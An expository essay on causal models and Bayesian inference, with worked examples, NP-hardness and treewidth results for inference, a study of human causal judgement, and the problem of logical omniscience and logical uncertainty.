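# Causal Models, Bayesian Inference and the Need for Logical Uncertainty

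## What does a causal model tell a Bayesian, and what does it take for granted?

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system influence one another. It combines a directed graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects, with equations that specify how each effect depends on its causes. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner assigns a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) to each way the world might be, then revises these credences by Bayes' rule after each observation. A causal model supplies the probabilities needed to reason from effects back to causes, as a doctor does when inferring a disease from a symptom.

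But reasoning backwards is also a calculation, and calculations take time. A bounded reasoner, one with limited time and memory, can know exactly how a system works and see some of its outputs, yet still be unable to work out what the unseen parts are doing. This is called logical uncertainty, which means not knowing what follows from things one already knows, such as the output of a program one has read but not run. Textbook accounts of causal inference leave it out because of how they define a causal model.

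### Structural equations

The geneticist Sewall Wright began pairing equations with causal diagrams in the 1920s. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, a survey by one of the founders of the modern theory, illustrates Wright's idea with a disease and its symptom. Let x be the severity of the disease and y the severity of the symptom. Then

y = βx + u

where β measures how strongly the disease drives the symptom, and u stands for everything else that could affect the symptom while the disease stays constant. Algebra allows anyone to turn this round into x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if symptoms caused diseases. Wright's diagram blocks that reading, because it has an arrow from disease to symptom and none going back. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, gets the same effect by treating the equals sign as an assignment in a computer program: compute the right-hand side,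 then store the result under the name on the left.

In general, each variable Xᵢ in the model has an equation of the form

Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

The parents of Xᵢ are the variables with arrows pointing straight into it, and Uᵢ is its error term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the error term combines all the causes of Xᵢ that the modeller left out. The word "error" doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake. Sometimes the modeller leaves a cause out for convenience. For example, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, suggests treating a delay due to weather as noise because the weather's influence is hard to model more precisely.

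If the arrows never form a loop, the values of the error terms determine the values of all the other variables. The reasoner can calculate them by solving the equations in order, causes before effects. Because the functions fᵢ involve no chance, a probability distribution over the error terms determines a probability distribution over the whole model.

Usually the reasoner can observe only some of the variables and has to infer the rest, called hidden variables, from those observations. Bayesian inference in a causal model consists of computing the posterior, which is the probability distribution over the hidden variables given the observations.

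### The Markov condition and screening off

The error terms must also be independent of one another. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) includes this in its formal definition, which requires the distribution over the error terms to be a product of separate distributions, one per variable. Other presentations are less explicit, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) refers to an assumption "hiding" in the equations.

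The requirement matters because of a theorem that Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991. If the error terms are independent, the variables satisfy the Markov condition, meaning that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given the values of its parents. A variable's descendants are the variables one can reach from it by following arrows forwards. Equivalently, the probability of any complete state of the system is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given its parents' values.

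The stock illustration is a wet pavement. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. The Markov condition then gives

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

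In Yudkowsky's example, the probability that it is summer is 0.25. In summer, the probability of no rain is 0.8 and the probability that the sprinkler is on is 0.3. If the sprinkler is on and there is no rain, the pavement is wet with probability 0.99, and wet pavement is slippery with probability 0.8. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 0.048 that all five are true.

The factor for wetness leaves out the season because, once the reasoner knows whether it is raining and whether the sprinkler is on, knowing the season adds nothing about whether the pavement is wet. Philosophers call this "screening off", a term from Hans Reichenbach. One variable screens off two others from each other when observing it makes them independent, and here rain and sprinkler jointly screen off season from wetness. If all five variables have just two values, an unrestricted probability distribution over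 them needs 31 numbers, while the product above needs 11. The saving comes from leaving out arrows, which is also risky because, as Pearl stresses, a missing arrow is a claim that there is no influence, whereas an arrow only allows for one.

An example of Yudkowsky's shows what happens when such a claim is false. Someone rolls a die, writes the result on a sheet of paper, and sends one sealed copy to Mongolia and another to Neptune. At each place a helper rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. A careless modeller might treat each envelope's contents as a separate local error term. The graph would then have no path between the two sums, which would imply that they are independent and that a total of 4 on Neptune has probability 1/12 whatever the total in Mongolia. But a total of 10 in Mongolia means that the envelope holds at least a 4, so the total on Neptune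 must be at least 5. The model fails because the two error terms are the same number. The remedy is to add that number to the graph as a variable with an arrow to each sum. Once the number is known, it screens off the two sums from each other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several sources of trouble besides shared causes. If the modeller records a common cause too coarsely, for example only as "high" or "low", it will usually fail to screen off its effects from one another, because each effect still carries information about the exact value. Measurements on two entangled particles can be perfectly opposed with no local common cause to screen one off from the other. Variables can also overlap by definition. If X, Y and Z are unrelated quantities, and we define A = X + Y and B = Y + Z, then A and B will be correlated because both sums include Y, although neither causes the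 other. The encyclopedia counts this as a poor choice of variables.

How seriously to take such failures depends on what kind of claim the Markov condition is, and the main writers in the field disagree about that. Pearl thinks that large-scale systems are deterministic, and that once a modeller includes enough variables, the factors left out are independent of one another. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat the condition more as an empirical assumption, which holds in a great many systems and which every randomised trial already relies on. Nancy Cartwright has argued that it need not hold where the world is indeterministic, while Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have defended it even in that case.

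### The wet pavement, worked in full

A smaller version of the pavement example shows an inference from start to finish. We fix the season, so that it no longer links rain and sprinkler, and ignore slipperiness. Rain has probability 0.3. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.4, independently of the rain. The pavement is wet if it rains or the sprinkler is on (or both), and otherwise dry, so there are four possible states of the world.

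| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | wet |
| yes | off | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | wet |
| no | on | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | wet |
| no | off | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | dry |

The reasoner looks out of the window and sees a wet pavement, but cannot see the sky or the sprinkler. Those are the hidden variables. The three wet rows add up to P(wet) = 0.58. Bayes' rule then gives

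P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / P(wet) = 1 × 0.3 / 0.58 ≈ 0.517

The credence in rain has risen from 0.3 to a little over one half. By the same rule, the credence that the sprinkler is on rises from 0.4 to about 0.690. The two credences add up to more than 1, which is consistent because it can rain while the sprinkler is on.

Now a neighbour mentions that the sprinkler is on. Only two rows remain, with probabilities 0.12 and 0.28, so the credence in rain returns to its original value, 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3. The sprinkler would have wetted the pavement in any weather, so the wetness is no longer evidence of rain. If the neighbour had said that the sprinkler was off, rain would have become certain. Before the neighbour speaks, the reasoner assigns probability 0.690 to hearing that the sprinkler is on and 0.310 to hearing that it is off. The reasoner's present credence in rain is the average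 of the two credences that could follow, weighted by these probabilities: 0.690 × 0.3 + 0.310 × 1 = 0.517.

Rain and sprinkler were independent, but observing their common effect made them dependent. This is the reverse of screening off, and statisticians call it Berkson's paradox. In Pearl's simpler example, two fair coins are independent until a witness reports that at least one landed tails. The probability that the first coin is tails is then 2/3, and it drops to 1/2 if the second coin also turns out to be tails.

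The direction of the arrows matters too. Suppose the reasoner wets the pavement with a bucket of water. Their credence in rain should stay at 0.3, because the bucket has replaced the usual causes of wetness. Observing that the pavement is wet requires a different calculation from making it wet, and a table of probabilities without the graph does not determine which calculation applies to the bucket.

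### A reasoner who calculates for free

The example assumes that the reasoner has the results of the arithmetic (four products, a sum and a division) as soon as the observation arrives. That is harmless with two hidden causes, but with thirty independent yes-or-no causes the same table would have more than a billion rows. Although there are shortcuts for many graphs, inference in a large model can take a lot of computation. Bayes' rule determines the posterior, but not what credence the reasoner should hold while still calculating it.

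The formal definitions make the same assumption. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* requires the functions fᵢ to be measurable, which is a mild technical condition, but sets no limit on how long they take to evaluate. A function that would take a thousand years to compute is allowed, just as "wet if rain or sprinkler" is. Yudkowsky notes that when a modeller writes out a causal model as equations, all the probability goes into the error terms and the rest is deterministic. So the model can represent uncertainty about the inputs, but not the uncertainty of a reasoner who knows the inputs and the function and does not know the result. This is because standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that anyone who holds a set of beliefs already knows all their logical consequences.

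Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein used a thought experiment to separate these two kinds of ignorance in *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, a 2015 technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A black box has one chute at the top and two at the bottom. When someone drops a ball into the top chute, a complicated mechanism inside carries it to either the left or the right chute.

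An outsider who does not know which contraption the box contains considers ten designs equally likely. Six of them send the ball left, so the outsider has a credence of 0.6 that it will come out on the left. If it does, the outsider rules out the other four designs and divides the credence equally among the remaining six. Uncertainty about which system or state one faces is called environmental uncertainty, and Bayes' rule handles it just as it handled the rain.

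An engineer, by contrast, has the blueprints. The engineer knows which design is in the box and understands every lever in it, but does not have time to trace the ball through them all. The engineer's uncertainty is logical, and no further fact about the design could help. To apply Bayes' rule, the engineer needs the probability of "left" given this design. That probability is either 1 or 0, but the engineer has not worked out which.

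The two kinds of ignorance usually occur together. Suppose the box contains a dial with a million settings, and someone turns it unseen before the ball drops. The ball comes out on the left. Bayes' rule gives a definite answer about the dial's setting, which the engineer gets by discarding the settings that don't send the ball left and rescaling the credences in the rest. The dial is an ordinary hidden variable in a causal model that the engineer knows completely. But to find out which settings to keep, the engineer would have to trace the ball's path up to a million times.

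According to MIRI's *New report*, the announcement that carries the paper's abstract, Soares and Fallenstein held that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty and that no satisfactory theory of it yet existed. Even without such a theory, some answers look better than others. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, which nobody has computed. A reasoner who has noticed that the digits tend to be evenly spread, and who knows nothing else about this one, should be roughly 10% confident that it is a 7. Arithmetic already fixes the digit, so a reasoner who knew all the consequences of arithmetic would assign a probability of 0 or 1, and the 10% must come from somewhere else. What should the engineer believe about the ball and the dial before the calculation is finished, and can Bayes' rule determine this?

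## How hard is it to infer hidden variables when the causal model is known?

Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2022) remark in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* that once someone has a Bayesian model and the data, the answer to virtually any question about the probability of a hypothesis follows "as a matter of logic". The engineer's problem would be minor if some method could always derive that answer in a few quick steps instead of tracing a million paths. Computer scientists have looked for such a method and have strong reasons to think none exists. The difficulty appears even in graphs where every equation is trivial.

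### A logic puzzle as a causal graph

The standard argument starts from the satisfiability problem. Given a logical formula, is there a way of making each of its letters true or false so that the whole formula comes out true? Here is a small example:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

Each bracket is a clause. Three steps turn the formula into a causal model:

1. For each letter, add a variable with no parents, and let the toss of a fair coin decide whether it is true.
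2. For each clause, add a variable whose parents are the letters in that clause. It is true exactly when the clause is.
3. Add a final variable, AND, whose parents are the clauses. It is true when all of them are true.

Only the coins involve chance. Suppose a reasoner observes that AND is true and wants to know how the coins landed. If x₁ is true, the second clause forces x₃ to be true, and the third then forces x₂ to be false. If x₁ is false, the first clause forces x₂ to be true, and the third then forces x₃ to be false. So 2 of the 8 equally likely assignments make AND true, which gives P(AND) = 1/4. Since x₁ is true in one of those two, P(x₁ | AND) = 1/2.

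For a formula with n letters, P(AND) is the fraction of the 2ⁿ possible assignments that satisfy it, so P(AND) is above zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Anyone with a fast way to calculate P(AND) in every such graph could therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly. The graph is easy to draw, because using a chain of two-parent ANDs avoids the enormous table that a single AND with many parents would need, and the graph then grows roughly in proportion to the formula. But checking the assignments one by one can take far too long. A formula with 100 letters has about 10³⁰ of them, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

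### What the theorems establish

Computer scientists usually state the results for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network has the same kind of graph as a causal model, but each variable has a table instead of an equation. The table gives the probability of each of the variable's values for every combination of its parents' values. Averaging over the error terms turns a causal model into a Bayesian network. A variable without an error term, such as a clause in the example, has a table of zeros and ones.

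The results also rely on the standard definition of an efficient method, which is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check efficiently. Satisfiability belongs to NP because a successful assignment is such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

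Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the proof encodes satisfiability problems in a network, as above, and that problem size here means the total size of the network's probability tables.

Perhaps a rough answer would be easier to get. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that in general it is not. Let p be the true conditional probability and V an estimate of it. Then V is an absolute approximation if

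p − ε ≤ V ≤ p + ε

and a relative approximation if

p/(1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ p(1 + ε)

According to *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, approximating a probability in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, whether the estimate must be within any fixed absolute error below 0.5 or within any constant factor of the true value. Always answering 0.5 keeps the absolute error to at most 0.5, so unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a smaller error bound for every network.

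The reason is that anyone with a device that estimates every posterior to within 0.49 could use it to solve the puzzle above, one letter at a time. The true value of P(x₁ | AND) is 1/2, so the device may return anything from 0.01 to 0.99. Any estimate above 1/2 means that the true probability is not zero, so if the device returns 0.7, some successful assignment has x₁ true. The user adds "x₁ is true" to the observations and moves on to x₂. The true probability is now 0, so the device returns at most 0.49 and the user sets x₂ to false. For x₃ the true probability is 1, so the device returns at least 0.51 and the user sets x₃ to true. The resulting assignment, (true, false, true), satisfies the formula. The same procedure works for any number of letters. If the formula has no solution, the user finds out by checking the final assignment.

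Dagum and Luby also proved that no efficient randomised algorithm can find either kind of approximation with high probability unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised solution, which complexity theorists think is false. We can easily estimate P(AND) itself to within a small absolute error by running the model forwards many times and counting how often AND is true. But if a formula with 100 letters has a single solution, P(AND) is about 10⁻³⁰ and the count will almost certainly be zero. An estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error, but it doesn't help a reasoner who has just observed that AND is true.

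*The Good Old Davis-Putnam Procedure Helps Counting Models* (2011) recounts that Dan Roth showed in 1996 how to reduce counting a formula's solutions to finding the probability that one node in a Bayesian network is true. Leslie Valiant had proved in 1979 that this counting problem is complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions instead of deciding whether one exists. Computer scientists believe #P is much harder than NP.

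Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. For example, the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) contains no "not", so making every letter true satisfies it, but finding P(AND) requires knowing that 5 of the 8 assignments do. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting is intractable even for formulas of this kind with very short clauses and few occurrences of each letter. For most of these restricted classes, approximating the count is intractable too. Huggins reports that Roth showed relative approximation to be #P-complete. That is probably too strong, because a randomised algorithm with access to a solver for NP problems could approximate such counts but is not thought to be able to compute them exactly.

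These are all worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, no method is fast on every network, but it doesn't follow that any particular network is hard, or that hard networks are common in medicine or engineering. Some questions about a network may also be easier to answer than others. Huggins describes an important exception that Dagum and Luby found in 1997. If changing the parents' values can never change the probability of any value of a variable by more than a moderate factor, an efficient randomised approximation exists. The AND variable violates this condition, since its probability of being true jumps from 0 to 1 when the last clause becomes true. Huggins concludes that the results point towards "determinism being the enemy". The engineer's contraption is also deterministic, since it works exactly as the blueprints describe, so this exception doesn't cover it.

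### Why some large graphs are easy

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty, because a reasoner need not list every possible state. Variable elimination removes the variables one at a time and replaces each with a small table of what it contributed. In the formula above, x₁ occurs only in the first two clauses. For each combination of x₂ and x₃, the reasoner counts the values of x₁ that satisfy both clauses, then checks the third clause.

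| x₂ | x₃ | Values of x₁ that satisfy clauses 1 and 2 | Clause 3 | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 2 | false | 0 |
| true | false | 1 | true | 1 |
| false | true | 1 | true | 1 |
| false | false | 0 | true | 0 |

The total is 2 solutions, as before, and the reasoner can forget about x₁ once the third column is complete. Forgetting variables makes little difference with three letters, but with the thirty causes of a wet pavement it avoids almost all of the billion-row table. Suppose each cause occurs with probability 0.02, independently of the others, and any one of them is enough to wet the pavement. The reasoner starts with a probability of 1 that the pavement is dry and multiplies it by 0.98 for each cause in turn, dropping the cause afterwards. After thirty multiplications the probability of a dry pavement is about 0.545, so P(wet) ≈ 0.455. The posterior for any one cause,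 given a wet pavement, is 0.02/0.455 ≈ 0.044.

The method works so well here because the reasoner only has to track a few variables at a time. But in a long formula whose clauses combine letters haphazardly, removing one letter produces a table over all the letters that shared a clause with it. Removing one of those letters brings in still more, and the tables soon become too large to store.

Treewidth measures how large the tables in variable elimination have to get. To find it, one joins every pair of variables that have a child in common and ignores the direction of the arrows. Then one adds lines until every loop of more than three variables has a shortcut across it. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group of variables that are all joined to one another, when the added lines are chosen to keep that group as small as possible. A simple chain of causes has treewidth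 1. The pavement with thirty causes has treewidth 2 if one writes "any of the thirty" as a series of two-way ORs, each adding one more cause. If all the variables are yes-or-no and the treewidth is w, elimination in the best order needs no table with more than 2^(w+1) rows.

*Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) credits Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter with showing in 1988 that treewidth is central to Bayesian inference. Their algorithm is efficient when both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are small. For a fixed treewidth, the running time of such methods grows only linearly with the size of the network. People who build practical networks therefore try to give each variable few parents.

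Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, argue that no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks of high treewidth can be efficient if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, is the conjecture that the time needed for satisfiability with three-letter clauses grows exponentially with the number of letters. Their argument uses the same kind of construction as above, but for puzzles whose variables may take more than two values. In their example, four variables can each be a, b or c, and four constraints restrict which values may go together. They arrange the AND variables so that the network has almost the same treewidth as the puzzle, which lets them carry over a known result about such puzzles. They allow that some other structural feature might make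 particular classes of high-treewidth networks easy.

### Are causal questions harder than probabilistic ones?

If the model is known, questions about interventions, such as wetting the pavement with a bucket, need about as much computation as purely probabilistic questions. The reasoner replaces the equation for wetness with "wet = yes" and carries out ordinary inference in the altered model. Mossé and colleagues cite a proof by Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz that finding the probability of a given causal query is complete for #P, the same complexity class as the purely probabilistic problem.

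Mossé and colleagues' own theorem concerns a reasoner who does not know the causal model. The reasoner has a list of statements, such as "the probability of rain is at least 0.3" and "if someone turned the sprinkler on, the pavement would be wet with probability 0.9", and wants to know whether any causal model makes them all true. Mossé and colleagues show how to systematically turn this problem into one about probabilities alone, and conclude that there is "no jump in computational complexity" between the two.

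In *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2025) found that the answer changes if the statements may use the summation sign Σ. They compared observational statements, interventional statements (about what would happen if someone set a variable) and counterfactual statements (for example, whether a patient who died unvaccinated would have lived if vaccinated). The table combines their results with earlier ones.

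| What the statements may contain | Observational | Interventional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and their sums, written out | NP | NP | NP |
| The same, with Σ | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Products as well, written out | ∃R | ∃R | ∃R |
| Products as well, with Σ | succ-∃R | succ-∃R | succ-∃R |

In the second row, the classes probably get harder from left to right. NP^PP covers problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check efficiently with the help of a counting step. PSPACE covers problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and NEXP allows proofs of exponential length. Nobody has proved that these three classes differ, but most researchers assume they do. The class ∃R contains problems equivalent to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and succ-∃R is the counterpart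 for huge sets that have a short description.

The two papers are consistent. Without Σ, a statement that averages over m yes-or-no variables has to list 2^m terms. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the problem, so this exponential length makes the problem look easier than it is. Even with Σ, the difference in difficulty between causal and probabilistic reasoning disappears once the statements may also contain products. That difference hardly matters for the engineer, who has the complete model, because inferring the dial's setting is then an ordinary probabilistic problem, though still a hard one.

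### Factoring 8051

Suppose someone draws two different two-digit primes at random and announces only their product, 8051. There are 21 two-digit primes, so there are 210 equally likely pairs. The causal model has a single arrow from the hidden variable (the pair) to the observed variable (the product). Its only equation is multiplication, which everyone knows, and it has no error term.

8051 has only one prime factorization, so the posterior probability that the pair is 83 and 97 is 1. A reasoner who has not had time to find the factors might still wonder whether one ends in 3 and the other in 7. This is true of 30 of the 210 pairs, so the reasoner's credence starts at 30/210, or about 0.14. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors, and 8051 ends in 1. So both factors end in 1 (10 pairs), both end in 9 (10 pairs), or one ends in 3 and the other in 7 (30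 pairs). Working this out raises the reasoner's credence to 30/50, or 0.6.

Next the reasoner divides 8051 by 4 and gets a remainder of 3. That can happen only if one factor leaves a remainder of 1 and the other a remainder of 3, which cuts the three groups to 6, 6 and 15 pairs.

| What the reasoner has worked out | Pairs left | Credence in "one ends in 3, the other in 7" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 210 | 30/210 ≈ 0.14 |
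| The last digit | 50 | 30/50 = 0.6 |
| The last digit and the remainder on division by 4 | 27 | 15/27 ≈ 0.56 |
| The full factorisation | 1 | 1 |

The model and the observation are the same in every row, and the posterior is always 1. This leaves probability theory itself with the problem of what the 0.6 and the 15/27 could mean. The second step lowered the reasoner's credence in a true claim, so more calculation did not bring the reasoner steadily closer to the truth. A lucky insight can end the process at once. Anyone who notices that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² can factor it as (90 − 7)(90 + 7) without observing anything new.

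This graph has treewidth 1, the lowest possible for two connected variables. With larger primes, inference is hard because the hidden variable can take so many values. This is why the guarantee for graphs of low treewidth also limits the number of values. One could instead give each digit of each factor its own variable and write out long multiplication as a graph. Then every variable has few values, but each digit of one factor shares a child with each digit of the other. If both factors have n digits, the treewidth is at least n.

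A laptop can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method allows ordinary computers to recover well-chosen primes of that size from their product in any practical amount of time. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do it in theory. Multiplying large random primes is thus a leading candidate for a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Any efficient algorithm that receives the function's output for a random input has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP.

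The theorems of Cooper, Dagum and Luby, and Roth do not show whether hard cases are rare. One-way functions, if they exist, are hard to invert for typical outputs. In that case, even some causal models with a single short equation would be hard to infer from, and a reasoner who knew the whole model and saw an ordinary output would almost never find the hidden value. Anyone told that value could quickly confirm it by running the model forwards.

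### People with the diagram in front of them

In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij contrast the intractability of Bayesian calculations with how easily and quickly people usually draw such conclusions. People may manage this by simplifying the problem. Fernbach and Rehder (2013) tested this explanation in *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* by teaching New York University undergraduates small causal models and asking them for probability judgements.

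The models described invented categories. For example, participants learned that high density causes a type of star called a Myastar to have many planets, and that other features can cause this too. They had to pass a test on the material, and they kept a diagram of the causal links while answering. They then judged how likely the effect was given the cause (prediction), or the cause given the effect (diagnosis), on a scale that Fernbach and Rehder converted to run from 0 to 20. If the main cause produces the effect with probability W and the alternatives together produce it with probability A, the correct prediction is

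P(effect | cause) = 1 − (1 − W)(1 − A)

In the first experiment, 96 participants were told directly that A, the strength of the alternative causes, was 25% for one effect and 75% for another. With a main cause of strength 40%, the correct predictions are 55% and 85%, but the strength of the alternatives made no difference to the participants' predictions. Their diagnoses moved in the right direction, averaging 15.1 with weak alternatives and 13.9 with strong ones.

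The second experiment, with another 96 participants, introduced a hidden variable. Half of them again read about "one or more other features". For the other half, the alternative cause was a single named feature, such as a very hot temperature, and they were not told whether the star had it. To find A, they had to multiply the strength of the alternative by the probability that it was present. Both groups ignored the alternatives when making predictions, which averaged 13.8 for strong alternatives and 13.7 for weak ones. In diagnosis, participants who were given A took its size into account, while those who had to average over the hidden feature did not, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

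The second group may have assumed that any unmentioned feature was absent. The third experiment tested this by telling 48 participants that the alternative cause was present, absent or unknown. When the alternative cause was unknown, its strength still had no significant effect on either kind of judgement. When it was present, strong alternatives raised the average prediction from 17.2 to 18.3 and lowered the average diagnosis from 13.5 to 12.1, both in the correct direction.

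Hidden variables cannot explain all of these errors, because participants in the first experiment neglected alternative causes in their predictions even though there were no hidden variables to average over. Participants also did not know how common each feature was, so Fernbach and Rehder could test only whether judgements moved in the right direction. Still, when the alternative cause was hidden, people left out a single multiplication in a model that they had just learned and could see on paper.

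## Why does probability theory have no place for an unfinished calculation?

The students in Fernbach and Rehder's experiments skipped a multiplication they could have done in a few seconds, so it seems fair to call their answers mistakes. Under the axioms of probability theory, an answer is also a mistake if the skipped calculation would have taken a thousand years.

### Certainty spreads to every consequence

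The axioms are short. No credence is below 0, every logical truth has credence 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. Now suppose that A implies B. Then B can be true in two ways that exclude each other, with A or without it. Since "A and B" amounts to the same thing as A alone,

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

If A implies B and P(A) = 1, then P(B) = 1. An agent whose beliefs obey probability theory must therefore be certain of everything implied by what it is certain of, whether the proof has one line or a billion. This requirement is called logical omniscience.

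Suppose a program adds up the first million prime numbers and prints the last digit of the total. Someone who has read the program and trusts the computer is certain what it does. That knowledge, together with arithmetic, implies exactly one of the ten statements "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and so on. By the inequality, the true statement must have credence 1 and the other nine 0. Giving each statement 0.1 therefore breaks the axioms, even though it seems modest and sensible.

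Likewise, if setting 412 of the dial in fact sends the ball right, the engineer with the blueprints has to lower their credence in 412 to 0 as soon as the ball appears on the left, even if tracing that path would take a week.

Small changes to the axioms don't help, because the usual textbook treatment assigns probabilities to sets of possible worlds. A claim corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. "2 + 2 = 4" is true in every possible world, and so is the correct statement about the last digit of the sum of the first million primes. The two claims correspond to the same set, so they must have the same probability, and the treatment can't represent that one is obvious and the other isn't.

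### The likelihood is a logical claim too

The problem extends beyond mathematics because Bayes' rule needs the likelihood, P(E | H), which is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true. By definition it equals P(E and H) / P(H), so it is 1 if H implies E and 0 if H rules E out. Scientists can be as unsure which of these holds as the engineer was about the ball, since deriving a prediction from a theory can take months.

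The philosopher Clark Glymour turned this into a well-known objection to Bayesian accounts of science. Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts slightly over time, by more than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers had established this more than half a century before 1915, when Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it accounted for the shift. By then everyone was certain of the evidence, so P(E) = 1. It follows that P(E | H) = 1 for any hypothesis with a credence above zero, and Bayes' rule gives

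P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = P(H)

So the shift could not have raised anyone's credence in Einstein's theory. Yet it did. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, traced the problem of old evidence to logical omniscience. He argued that Einstein became more confident in general relativity because he discovered that it entailed the known shift in Mercury's perihelion. A logically omniscient physicist could never make that discovery, because they would see every consequence of the theory as soon as anyone formulated it. Their initial credence in the theory would already take its fit with Mercury into account, so Glymour would be right that the known shift could not raise it. The same is true of an ordinary physicist who builds a hypothesis specifically to explain a known fact. Garber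 set aside the question of why the shift still counts as good evidence for people who have long known about the derivation. He thought that one could answer it by asking how they would have reacted if they had not known about the shift.

This diagnosis makes it hard to treat logical omniscience as a harmless idealisation. If scientists change their minds about the physical world by working out what their theories imply, then a theory that covers learning from observation but not learning by calculation is incomplete even as an account of how they learn about the physical world. Garber also thought the standard view absurd in itself. He thought it no more irrational not to know the smallest prime above one million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

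### Savage's bet on a digit of pi

Leonard Savage, who gave the theory of personal probability its best-known axioms, raised this difficulty in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that allowing for the effort of thinking within the theory would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. Ian Hacking quoted the passage in his reply that year, later reprinted in a collection (Hacking (2012), *Slightly more realistic personal probability*).

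The statistician I. J. Good thought that credences which change through thinking alone were a normal part of reasoning. He called them "evolving" and later "dynamic" probabilities, and chess was one of his main examples. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules determine the result of perfect play, but a player's credence in winning still changes during half an hour of analysis. The program that adds up primes is a simpler example. Its total is odd, because every prime except 2 is odd and the program adds 2 to 999,999 odd numbers. Anyone who notices this can lower their credence in each even last digit from 0.1 to 0 and raise their credence in each odd one from 0.1 to 0.2.

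Is that 0.2 the same kind of thing as a credence of 0.2 in rain? Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, approach the question through a betting game devised by Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability. A bookmaker names a price for an uncertain quantity X. An opponent chooses a stake α, which may be positive or negative, and the bookmaker receives α × (X − price). The bookmaker's prices are coherent if no choice of stakes guarantees the bookmaker a loss.

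Let X be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. A price of 0.6 is then safe, because whichever sign the opponent chooses for α, the bookmaker gains in one of the two cases. But suppose X is a remote digit of pi, and the digit happens to be 7. There is only one possible case. If the bookmaker names 4.5, the average of the ten digits, the opponent picks α = −1 and the bookmaker loses 2.5 for certain. The only coherent price is 7. In de Finetti's game, then, the two uncertainties do differ in kind. A price of 0.6 for rain reflects two possible outcomes, while a price of 4.5 for the digit is wrong by an amount the bookmaker doesn't know.

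Seidenfeld and colleagues accept this and propose to measure the error. Their "rate of incoherence" compares the loss an opponent can guarantee with the size of the stakes. In the simplest version, someone with credence 0.6 in a mathematical truth loses 0.4 on a stake of 1, and someone with credence 0.9 loses 0.1, so the second person is less incoherent. The measure allows for degrees of incoherence, which the axioms alone do not. But it is of limited use to someone in the middle of a calculation like this, because they could work out their own rate only by finding the answer.

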